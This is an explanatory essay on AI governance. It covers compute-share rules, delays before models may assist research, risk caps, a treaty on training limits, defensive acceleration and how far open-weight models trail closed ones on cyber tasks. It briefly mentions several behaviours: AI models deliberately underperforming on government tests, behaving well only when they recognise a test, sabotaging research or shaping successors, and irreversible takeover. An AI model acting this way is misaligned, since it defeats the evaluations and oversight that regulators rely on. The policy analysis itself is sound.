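The next option is to require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to certain uses, for example 70 percent to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 left to develop better models. The group assumes in its forecasting model that the safety work would also improve capabilities about as much as another 5,000 chips used for development would.

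Auditors working inside each company would check where the computing power went. They would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, since many projects involve both. Companies would therefore have to publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would then pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. The government would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

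Companies could also get around this. A company could pay an outside firm to run its models and send back useful training data, or it could train on records of its customers' conversations. The group would ban both. A company could also train a model to do badly on the government's tests, though auditors might detect this by giving the model extra training on the same kinds of task. If researchers had to publish everything, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent, allowing some exceptions, and raising the share once the system works.

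Another option limits which models companies may use for AI research. A model could help only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, so one that finished on January 1, 2027, could not assist until October 1. This would slow the cycle in which each new model helps to build the next. It would also delay when a model might be able to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. The public would probably get new models before the company's researchers could use them. The rule would have little effect if AI contributed little to research, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose it.

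To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it admits that companies might exploit the exemptions and would drop them if that happened. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post added that it is hard to say when training ends, because developers can keep adjusting a model, and that more capable models could accumulate without giving researchers real-world evidence about their behavior.

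The most ambitious option is to cap risk directly. Several outside groups would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the law would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit. Companies could move quickly when they had strong evidence of safety, and they would have a reason to choose safer methods, even less efficient ones.

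The group's example limits each company to an average takeover risk of roughly 1 percent per month. The group assumes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work. It puts the chance that AI would irreversibly take over at 75 percent without regulation and about 40 percent with it. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴), close to the group's target. But if regulation stretched the transition to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent, so a law of this kind would also need to limit total risk.

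The group calls 1 percent enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It also concedes that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that nobody can be sure the assessors are accurate. The cap might give companies little reason to do long-term safety research. A government could also use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with compute shares that apply equally to everyone.

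All four options need either strong whistleblower protections or outsiders with deep access to the companies. Another commenter noted that the only example of access like an employee's was the work at Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic could withdraw its permission, whereas bank examiners have a legal right of entry.

The group thinks the US government could impose pacing today with very little preparation. Another reader replied that no existing statute mentions compute shares or capability limits, and that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. The government moved much faster against Anthropic and OpenAI this summer, but only to restrict access to finished models.

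### A treaty with limits on training

A domestic law leaves companies in other countries free to continue. The AI Futures Project argues that an American law would still slow Chinese developers, because they learn from American models and methods. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, whereas an international agreement could delay development by years or even decades.

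Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such an agreement to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until people can do so safely. Carlsmith notes that their plan focuses on a case in which the United States and China both join voluntarily and press other countries to follow.

Under the treaty, member states would ban training runs above one compute threshold and monitor those above a lower one. They would also track AI chips and keep large clusters of them in declared data centers, where inspectors could check how operators used the chips.

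Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, for example, a developer could legally train a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²³ operations by the rule of thumb from the first section (6 × parameters × tokens). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations and would be illegal. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would reach the ceiling in about 29 days. Inspectors would therefore have to watch clusters far smaller than those that companies use for frontier models.

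A fixed ceiling would also weaken with time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, the ceiling would have to fall to an eighth after two years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. Carlsmith suggests that the limits could tighten as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research that produces better methods. But such research is much harder to monitor than a data center, and Carlsmith is frightened by the surveillance needed to be confident of catching it.

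Carlsmith would prefer a system that can approve new development as well as forbid it. A domestic regulator could examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors, but an international body inspecting American and Chinese projects might leak each country's methods to the other. A treaty that only prohibits development avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't settle how anyone would show that it was safe to resume. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce limits on computing for at least a few years, but he has serious doubts about several decades.

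Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice some beneficial uses of AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on companies and financial markets. Inspections could expose sensitive information, and governments could abuse some of the new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing toward superintelligence is more dangerous.

On whether governments could make the effort, Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The war shows that states can do a great deal when they believe their survival is at stake. But the Allies were fighting enemies who had already invaded other countries, while supporters of a treaty need governments to act before a comparable disaster happens.

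## The case that law can redirect AI but not hold it back

Some people think governments can influence AI but have little control over when a capability arrives, because too many companies and countries want it. In their view, law can still change the form a capability takes, the safeguards that come with it and whether defenses are ready first. Bostrom's comparison of research to sand filling a box fits this view. Its supporters recommend several policies, and a government could adopt any of them without the others.

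### Protective technology first

Bostrom's advice to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones is known as differential technological development. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses on speeding up the protective ones. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes his "defensive acceleration" as an attempt to avoid a future in which governments develop the most powerful AI in secret.

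A government can promote protective technology by funding it, buying it, or giving defenders early access to powerful models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends models that learn a system's normal activity so they can quickly spot and contain an attack.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide to early access for cyber defenders, proposes three levels of restriction. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely, check and monitor the users of riskier ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few carefully vetted defenders. It warns against denying access to everyone, because attackers can steal a model, use an open one or build their own, and defenders without similar tools would become increasingly exposed.

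With early access, defenders can find flaws before attackers do and software makers can fix them, so the capability does less damage once it spreads. The policy is working if defenders fix a growing share of serious flaws before anyone exploits them. The number of grants a government awards is a much weaker measure of success, because companies might have built the same tools without the money.

### Narrower or less autonomous systems

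Law could also influence what kind of AI companies build. In 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre made the case for "tool AI" in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is highly capable but not general. Aguirre expects tools that lack at least one of the three properties to provide most of what people want from AI, including faster medical research, though he accepts that some cures would take longer.

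Aguirre would rely mainly on liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would face milder rules. Executives would have to weigh the extra profit from a general, autonomous system against the risk of ruinous damages, and some would build a more limited tool instead. He also wants public money for research on proving mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as a working off-switch.

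If liability had this effect, money and staff would move from general-purpose agents to specialized or closely supervised systems, and the shift would be larger in places with the rule. But a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Aguirre would therefore add hard limits on computing, so his plan is partly an attempt to hold AI back.

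### Building capacity before writing rules

Winter and Bullock, who are legal scholars, would postpone most decisions about what companies may build. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to manage it.
- A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
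- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well, a strategy they call radical optionality.

Under their plan, developers would report sensitive information to a federal agency, publish the rest and eventually submit to audits. The government would protect whistleblowers, set security standards for model weights and pay enough to recruit experts. Winter and Bullock think these duties can be very light. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

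Through these measures, officials learn what models can do and expert staff can judge when to act, but the measures do not redirect development by themselves. Legislators could also pass "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a set condition occurs, and let an agency update legal definitions. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 shows why definitions matter. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, DeepSeek released a leading model built on another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

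If the strategy has worked, officials in an emergency should be able to explain the danger quickly, with evidence, and restrict only what causes it. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's June directive did not meet that standard.

A well-informed agency could still lack the power to act. Winter and Bullock do not recommend wider emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. They also point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Unless Congress enacts if-then rules while the danger is still hypothetical, officials might see the danger coming but have to wait for legislation before they could act.

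### Using the time before wide access

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of running a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that rules aimed at the frontier can focus on the few largest computing clusters, but rules aimed at a fixed capability have to cover more people every year as its cost falls. She thinks that trying to keep such a capability, for example helping a novice attack the power grid, from everyone indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective. She would instead use the time between its first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

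Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, or by testing models early enough to see a capability coming. During the buffer, they can require companies that make DNA to screen orders, stockpile protective equipment, or help utilities improve their security. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. She also observed that capabilities often move from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip in only a couple of years. If both judgments are right, that buffer will run out around 2027.

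*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. A government can therefore reduce harm through adaptation even if it fails to slow the spread at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely even more on preparation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that limits on access delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most, and that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat them. Better defenses at hospitals and banks help wherever an attack comes from. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs and find flaws on a scale no person can match. Anyone can download fuzzers, yet they became standard tools of defense.

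The two scientists also explain why governments neglect this kind of work. It takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies.

If the preparations succeed, damage from attacks should not jump when open-weight models gain a dangerous capability. But a year with little damage might only mean that nobody tried. Officials would learn more by hiring experts to try to break into consenting hospitals and utilities with the newest models, and recording how often they succeed.

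### One cyber capability, from defenders to open weights

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the makers did not know about, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic first gave the model to about 50 organizations. It announced that it was expanding access to about 200 on June 2, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary review, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

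At this stage, law can influence who gets access first. Under the order, officials help choose which trusted partners receive a model after the government's early review. The Treasury Department must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the work of finding flaws and distributing fixes, including to rural hospitals and community banks. Federal grants also go to companies that build AI tools for finding flaws.

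The order was meant to steer AI companies without slowing them. A draft allowed 90 days for the government's review. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because the review could run alongside companies' other preparations without delaying releases. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their say over partners against companies they were in conflict with.

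Once the public can use such a model, the law can require its developer to refuse dangerous requests, verify security researchers and close attackers' accounts. The government can also have the model withdrawn, as it did in June. But public access lets rivals train on the model's answers.

Once an open-weight model has the same capability, these rules no longer protect anyone, because users can remove the refusals and no company sees what they ask. The government can still prosecute attackers and require operators of important systems to install fixes and prepare to recover from attacks.

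How much this sequence achieves depends largely on the time between defenders' first access to a model and the release of an open model that matches it. As an invented example, suppose that defenders need one month to find the flaws and write fixes. Well-staffed companies then close half of their remaining flaws every two months, while hospitals and small utilities take six months to close half. If the interval is T months and the halving time is h months, the share of flaws still open when the open model is released is 2^(−(T − 1)/h).

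| Interval | Flaws still open at well-staffed companies | Flaws still open at hospitals and small utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2% | 28% |
| 6 months | 18% | 56% |
| 3 months | 50% | 79% |
| 1 month | 100% | 100% |

With a six-month interval, helping hospitals fix flaws as fast as the companies do would cut the share of hospitals' flaws still open from 56 to 18 percent. Doubling the interval instead would cut it only to 28 percent. With a three-month interval, the same help would leave half the flaws open, and with a one-month interval it would achieve nothing.

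A government review can also shorten the time defenders have to fix flaws. If it delayed their access by a month but did not delay the open model, a three-month interval would become two months, and the companies would have 71 percent of their flaws unfixed instead of 50 percent. The review would not delay defenders if, as Sacks expected, it overlapped with work the developer would have done anyway.

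### What weak rules can achieve

Most AI safety laws so far mainly require companies to publish or report information. People who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence have reason to ask whether to support them.

Weak rules probably have little direct effect on the risk of extinction. A required test might catch a dangerous flaw, but a model that recognizes the test could behave well only during the test. Most frontier companies already publish safety plans, and requiring them to do so does not make the plans good. Requiring companies to announce large training runs does little unless an agency can act on the announcements. Strict security rules could do more by keeping rivals from copying a model, but rules strict enough to stop skilled thieves would not count as weak regulation.

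Weak rules may do more good by alerting officials to warning signs. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an AI company sees a serious warning sign before a disaster. Suppose also that a reporting rule raises the chance that officials hear about the sign from 40 to 80 percent, and that officials who hear about it respond effectively a quarter of the time. The rule then raises the chance of an effective response by 5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). That gain would rise to 10 points if better staff and clearer powers doubled the officials' success rate, and fall to zero if officials could do nothing.

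A weak law might also make a stronger one easier to pass, or convince politicians that they have done enough, and there are historical examples of both. Psychologists have found mixed evidence that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, and legislatures may behave differently anyway. Advocates of a ban lose little by supporting a weak bill if it does not compete with a stronger one. Winter and Bullock, who oppose a ban, urge its supporters to back reporting rules in the meantime because these have a better chance of passing.

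### Objections from both sides

People who want to restrain AI development reply that some dangers may have no defense. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that law can make the first two harder to get. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help with loss of control, noting that people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. Preparing defenses is therefore not a substitute for restraint if loss of control is the main worry.

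Barnett argues that steering AI takes largely the same monitoring as stopping it. That is true of Aguirre's limits on computing and of any if-then rule that depends on what a company is training. But officials can require DNA orders to be screened or hospital software to be repaired without inspecting AI data centers.

Skeptics of regulation doubt that officials can tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project, which proposes reserving computing power for safety research, concedes that auditors would struggle with this. In cybersecurity the two can be the same, since improving a model's ability to find flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that rules tied to a technical design encourage companies to build systems that obey the wording but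 defeat the purpose.

The same paper recommends regulating what AI systems do and the consequences. A government could, for example, pay for flaws that defenders have fixed rather than for projects that a company labels as safety research. Officials can more easily check whether a hospital has installed a fix than whether an experiment at an AI company will make the next model safer. But rules based on use and consequences are harder to write for general-purpose models, because developers do not build them for one particular use.

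## The case that law comes too late and stops at the border

The fourth view is that lawmakers learn what a technology does only after people have come to depend on it, and that the rules they then write apply only in their own territory. Some who hold this view go further and argue that restraining AI by law would leave the world in more danger than doing nothing.

### Too early to know, too late to change

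The argument that law comes too late is older than modern AI. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, a government could change it fairly easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and other technologies depend on it and would have to change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the early ignorance is hard to avoid because many effects appear only when people use a technology on a large scale.

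Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, describe a related difficulty they call the pacing problem, in which technology speeds up while the institutions that oversee it, if anything, slow down. (The name is unrelated to proposals to pace AI development.) In his own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant blames gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and slow courts. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful rules at all.

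Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, gives American air pollution law as one example of how statutes become outdated. Congress tied a set of requirements to a particular ozone standard, but the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the requirements as written would have been absurd. Frazier expects something similar to happen to the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's AI laws.

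A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, since officials would be deciding earlier, when they know less. The dilemma is somewhat milder for AI than usual because AI arrives in successive models. Officials can learn from one model before the next appears, and developers can test for some dangers before release. But this helps only with dangers that show up in a test or in a weaker model.

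Collingridge did not conclude that governments should give up. He thought they should spend less effort on prediction and make decisions that they could later reverse or correct. An invented example shows when this helps. Suppose that restricting a technology costs society 1 unit a year for ten years, and that after two years researchers will know whether it is dangerous. If it is dangerous and the government has waited, it does 25 units of harm that a late law cannot prevent, and the law still costs 8 units over the remaining eight years. If p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, the expected costs are:

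| Policy | Expected cost | Cost if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait two years for evidence | 33p | 6.6 |
| Restrict for all ten years | 10 | 10 |
| Restrict for two years, then continue only if there is danger | 2 + 8p | 3.6 |

The reversible restriction is better than waiting whenever p is above 8 percent. But if legislators never lifted it, the loss would be 10 units whatever the evidence showed, and the restriction would be better than waiting only if p were above about 30 percent. This is a reason for sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. Marchant and colleagues discuss these clauses among other remedies.

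Once an AI model's weights are published, nobody can take them back, whereas a government can end a delay when it likes. Collingridge's remedy therefore supports some early restrictions, though people often cite his dilemma against them. But a delay can also have lasting effects if a foreign rival takes the lead in the meantime.

### Koonin's three constraints

Koonin argues that no country can control global AI development because outsiders cannot verify what developers are doing, governments follow their own interests, and AI's benefits are too broad for the public to forgo.

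He argues that AI development is harder to verify than weapons programs. A nuclear program needs plants and materials that inspectors can find. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA can flag orders for dangerous sequences, and a country planning an attack might first vaccinate its own people. He argues that AI development leaves no such trace, because training a dangerous model looks from the outside like training a commercial one. He says nobody could distinguish a 70-billion-parameter model training on rented chips from a weather forecast, and that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account".

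Renting enough chips to train a model of that size would be expensive. By the rule of thumb from the first section, training it on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about four months on a thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A project of that size might still escape notice, but a frontier developer uses 10 to 100 times as many chips, which are harder to hide because they need large buildings and a great deal of power. Koonin's argument is therefore much stronger for models behind the frontier.

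The difficulty of verifying a pause counts more heavily against a pause of decades than against one of a year or two, because a hidden project has more time to catch up. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* considers a case in which the computing power needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months. A hidden project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could then catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, since fewer people would be working on them with fewer chips, though automated research could speed up progress.

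Koonin would still accept narrow international agreements, for example on AI systems that design biological weapons. He takes DNA screening as a model, but screening works because there is a physical order to check. A ban on training such a system would have the same detection problem he describes for AI in general.

Koonin cites climate agreements as evidence that self-interest undermines international commitments. Governments signed them and then withdrew, revised their targets or let emissions rise, because the costs were immediate and fell on identifiable groups while the benefits were distant and shared. He expects AI agreements to do worse because AI also brings military power. He argues that a treaty would bind the wrong side, because democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states could cheat in private.

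However, states have sometimes given up technologies with strategic value. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* lists radiological and weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet internet and dozens of nuclear weapons programs that governments cancelled voluntarily. It argues that people are too pessimistic about restraint because they easily miss such cases or misread their causes. The cases need sorting before anyone draws lessons for AI, since a government gives up much less by dropping an impractical aircraft than a working weapon. Self-interest can also favor restraint, as in Carlsmith's two-country example, but only if both governments believe the danger is serious.

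Koonin's remaining constraint is political. Limits on AI, he argues, would require countries to forgo better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development, higher crop yields and economic growth, whereas limits on nuclear weapons required most countries to forgo a means of mass destruction. Doctors, farmers, teachers and software developers would all object, and he doubts that any administration could hold out against them for long. He adds that most public opposition to AI in America concerns its energy needs and its use in hiring, policing and the media, so it provides little support for limits on development.

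But a limit on new frontier models would preserve the benefits of existing ones, and many of Koonin's examples are already in use. Aguirre made a similar case for more limited systems in *Close the Gates* (2023), but Carlsmith suspects the sacrifice would be greater than Aguirre hopes. If curing a common disease required the next generation of models, patients would have a strong reason to oppose a delay, but they would have to believe in a cure that nobody had yet seen.

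### The argument in Washington

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have made a shorter version of the self-interest argument. In September 2026, Trump answered Amodei's call to slow down with "whoever wins AI wins". According to Koonin, Trump had already withdrawn a more ambitious draft of his June order on AI testing, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership.

Johnson agreed on September 15 that AI is serious and that companies must develop it safely. But he said that the leading companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and could slow down themselves if they wanted to. He said that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* contrasts this with the position of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, who wanted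 Congress to act immediately to slow things down.

Johnson's suggestion that companies slow down voluntarily does not address the risk that a company acting alone will lose its customers to rivals. His point about China is harder to answer because it depends on how long an American lead would last and how much regulation would shorten it.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes the race with China as given and asks whether giving up safeguards would help to win it. Abiri thinks this strategy makes sense only if a lead lasts, if safeguards slow development enough to matter, and if being first brings more security than it destroys. On a public leaderboard where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. It shrank even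 though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that if leads vanish within months, a country that abandons its safeguards accepts permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

These figures are nearly two years old, and a ranking based on users' preferences can miss differences on harder tasks. Abiri also allows that a short lead could be worth having if a country could use it to gain a decisive advantage. Rapid catch-up is a problem for advocates of restraint too. If China is only months behind and can progress without copying American models, a pause by American companies alone would give safety researchers only a few months before the same danger arose in China.

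Abiri argues that safeguards cause little delay, citing a British scheme for testing new financial products under supervision that cut authorization time by 40 percent. This is weak evidence about frontier AI, since the scheme covered another industry and its firms may have been unusually well prepared. The example also supports only laws meant to redirect AI, because a law meant to slow development cannot be defended on the grounds that it causes little delay.

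Abiri does show that China regulates AI. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, and Baidu's Ernie Bot waited about six months for approval. But Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules, and Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The rules also apply to services offered to the public and leave companies free to train more capable models. They are evidence that Beijing will delay a product to keep political control, but not that it will limit development for safety.

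### How regulation could do harm

The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses four short fictional stories to illustrate the claim that regulation backfires. In one, a safety researcher has spent two months looking for dangerous capabilities in a new model and wants to continue. Her manager orders her to stop and work only on satisfying a regulator about a minor fault in face recognition, under rules that legislators wrote before a major technical advance. Koonin fears that even the documentation rules he supports could turn into "compliance theater". Regulators could reduce this risk by setting broad goals and letting examiners decide what to test, but companies would then find it harder to predict what the law required.

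In another story, the United States shuts down its AI companies in a panic. Researchers move to India and Australia, China continues, and within one to four years AI is as advanced as before but controlled by less careful people. Koonin contrasts AI companies with banks, which cannot escape their supervisors because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company could escape by moving abroad or publishing its models.

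AI companies also depend on things that are hard to move, such as data centers, power supplies and staff. Publishing a model to escape regulation would give away the company's most valuable asset. In a survey that Abiri cites, 43 percent of British technology founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the evidence submitted with it also described shortages of capital and skilled staff. If founders are thinking about leaving for those reasons, the survey is weak evidence of what a safety law would do.

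Regulation could also favor large, established companies. In the essay's second story, officials refuse computing power to a small group that wants to study how models work, but approve requests from leading AI companies and defense contractors whose projects fit the forms. In the fourth, a licensing rule for large training runs removes the useful open models from the market. Everyone then has to buy AI from a few companies, which become richer and more powerful than the government.

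A high compute threshold can exempt small developers at first, but one that falls as methods improve would eventually cover smaller companies and university laboratories. Advocates of a falling threshold would have to decide in advance how to give those developers fair access to approval.

Carlsmith's main concern is that international restraint could concentrate power, because it might require a single joint project or one country strong enough to impose limits on the rest. He is less worried about domestic regulators, because an agency can approve AI systems without building any, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft that others build. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and setting expiry dates, and he notes that unregulated AI could also concentrate power.

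Carlsmith also warns that badly designed restrictions could provoke a backlash or turn AI safety into a partisan fight without making anyone safer. He adds that progress held back during a pause might arrive all at once afterward. In September, the issue had not yet split neatly along party lines. WYSO reports that Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke separately at the same Washington event in favor of restricting the technology.

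Carlsmith still favors restraint despite these objections. He argues that a danger to everyone alive would justify an unusual effort, and that people who call such an effort impossible rely too much on present politics, which could change quickly as evidence of danger accumulates. But high stakes do not make a bad law effective, and Carlsmith accepts that the available restrictions could do more harm than good even while a serious risk from AI remains.

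### What would refute the skeptics

Part of this dispute is over questions of values, such as how much extra risk of extinction a country should accept to keep an authoritarian rival from leading in AI. Evidence cannot settle such questions, but most of the skeptics' premises are empirical.

| Premise | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Law always arrives too late | Binding rules repeatedly take effect before the capabilities they target have spread |
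| Officials cannot know the harm in time | Tests before release reliably predict harms that later occur, while developers can still change the model |
| Nobody can verify limits on development | In trials, inspectors find most hidden training runs above a set size, with few false alarms |
| Governments break costly agreements | Rival states keep to a limit on AI for years, although breaking it would bring a clear advantage |
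| The public will not forgo the benefits | A limit survives changes of government after voters have seen what it costs them |
| Restraint hands the lead to others | Foreign developers slow down too, or fail to overtake, when the leading country's companies slow |
| Strict rules drive developers abroad | Companies keep their staff, chips and training runs in a country after it adopts such rules |
| Regulation entrenches large companies | New developers enter and gain customers at least as easily under the rules as before |

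## How fast capabilities spread

Whether law comes too late depends partly on how fast capabilities spread. The easiest part to measure is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed models, which stay on their developers' servers.

### How far open models trail

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI published *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, an estimate based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the highest-scoring open model to date and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

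"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. When they instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind under the stricter rule. But the plausible range for its score was 148 to 159, so it may have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro.

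*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures based on a different method and index. It measures the number of days between the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score and the release of the open model's weights. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind on December 1. Among earlier flagships, Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130.

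By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The lag falls when a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Release-day figures therefore measure the lag at its shortest, whereas Epoch AI's average includes the time between releases.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The lag was 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take a decade of security experience. It also tested the models on simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, roughly 20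 hours of work for a human expert.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On the network, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was behind the frontier even when it was released, so its lag there was longer than the headline range. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also warns against applying the findings to other capabilities.

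Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later estimate from Epoch AI, in which the newer GLM-5.3 leads the open models. This estimate shows no sign that the cyber gap is still shrinking, though the two groups used different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in an unrelated skill, working out furniture assembly from photographs.

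A few months more or less matter a good deal to defenders. In the earlier patching example, a four-month interval would leave 35 percent of flaws open at well-staffed companies and 71 percent at hospitals and small utilities. A seven-month interval would leave about 13 and 50 percent open, respectively. Defenders who get a model before its public release have somewhat longer to patch.

### Why dangerous abilities may spread faster or slower

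Benchmarks can make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Developers can tune a model to public tests, which Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares to take-home exams. Edwards and Emberson note evidence that open models do relatively worse on private tests.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a public set of high-school math competition problems, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7 percent, compared with 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for GPT-5.5. Its developer, Z.ai, had placed its coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on this private test. The math problems could not have revealed the difference,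 because all the leading models solve nearly all of them.

A model can also be much further behind in one dangerous skill than on a general score. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, measured how well the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

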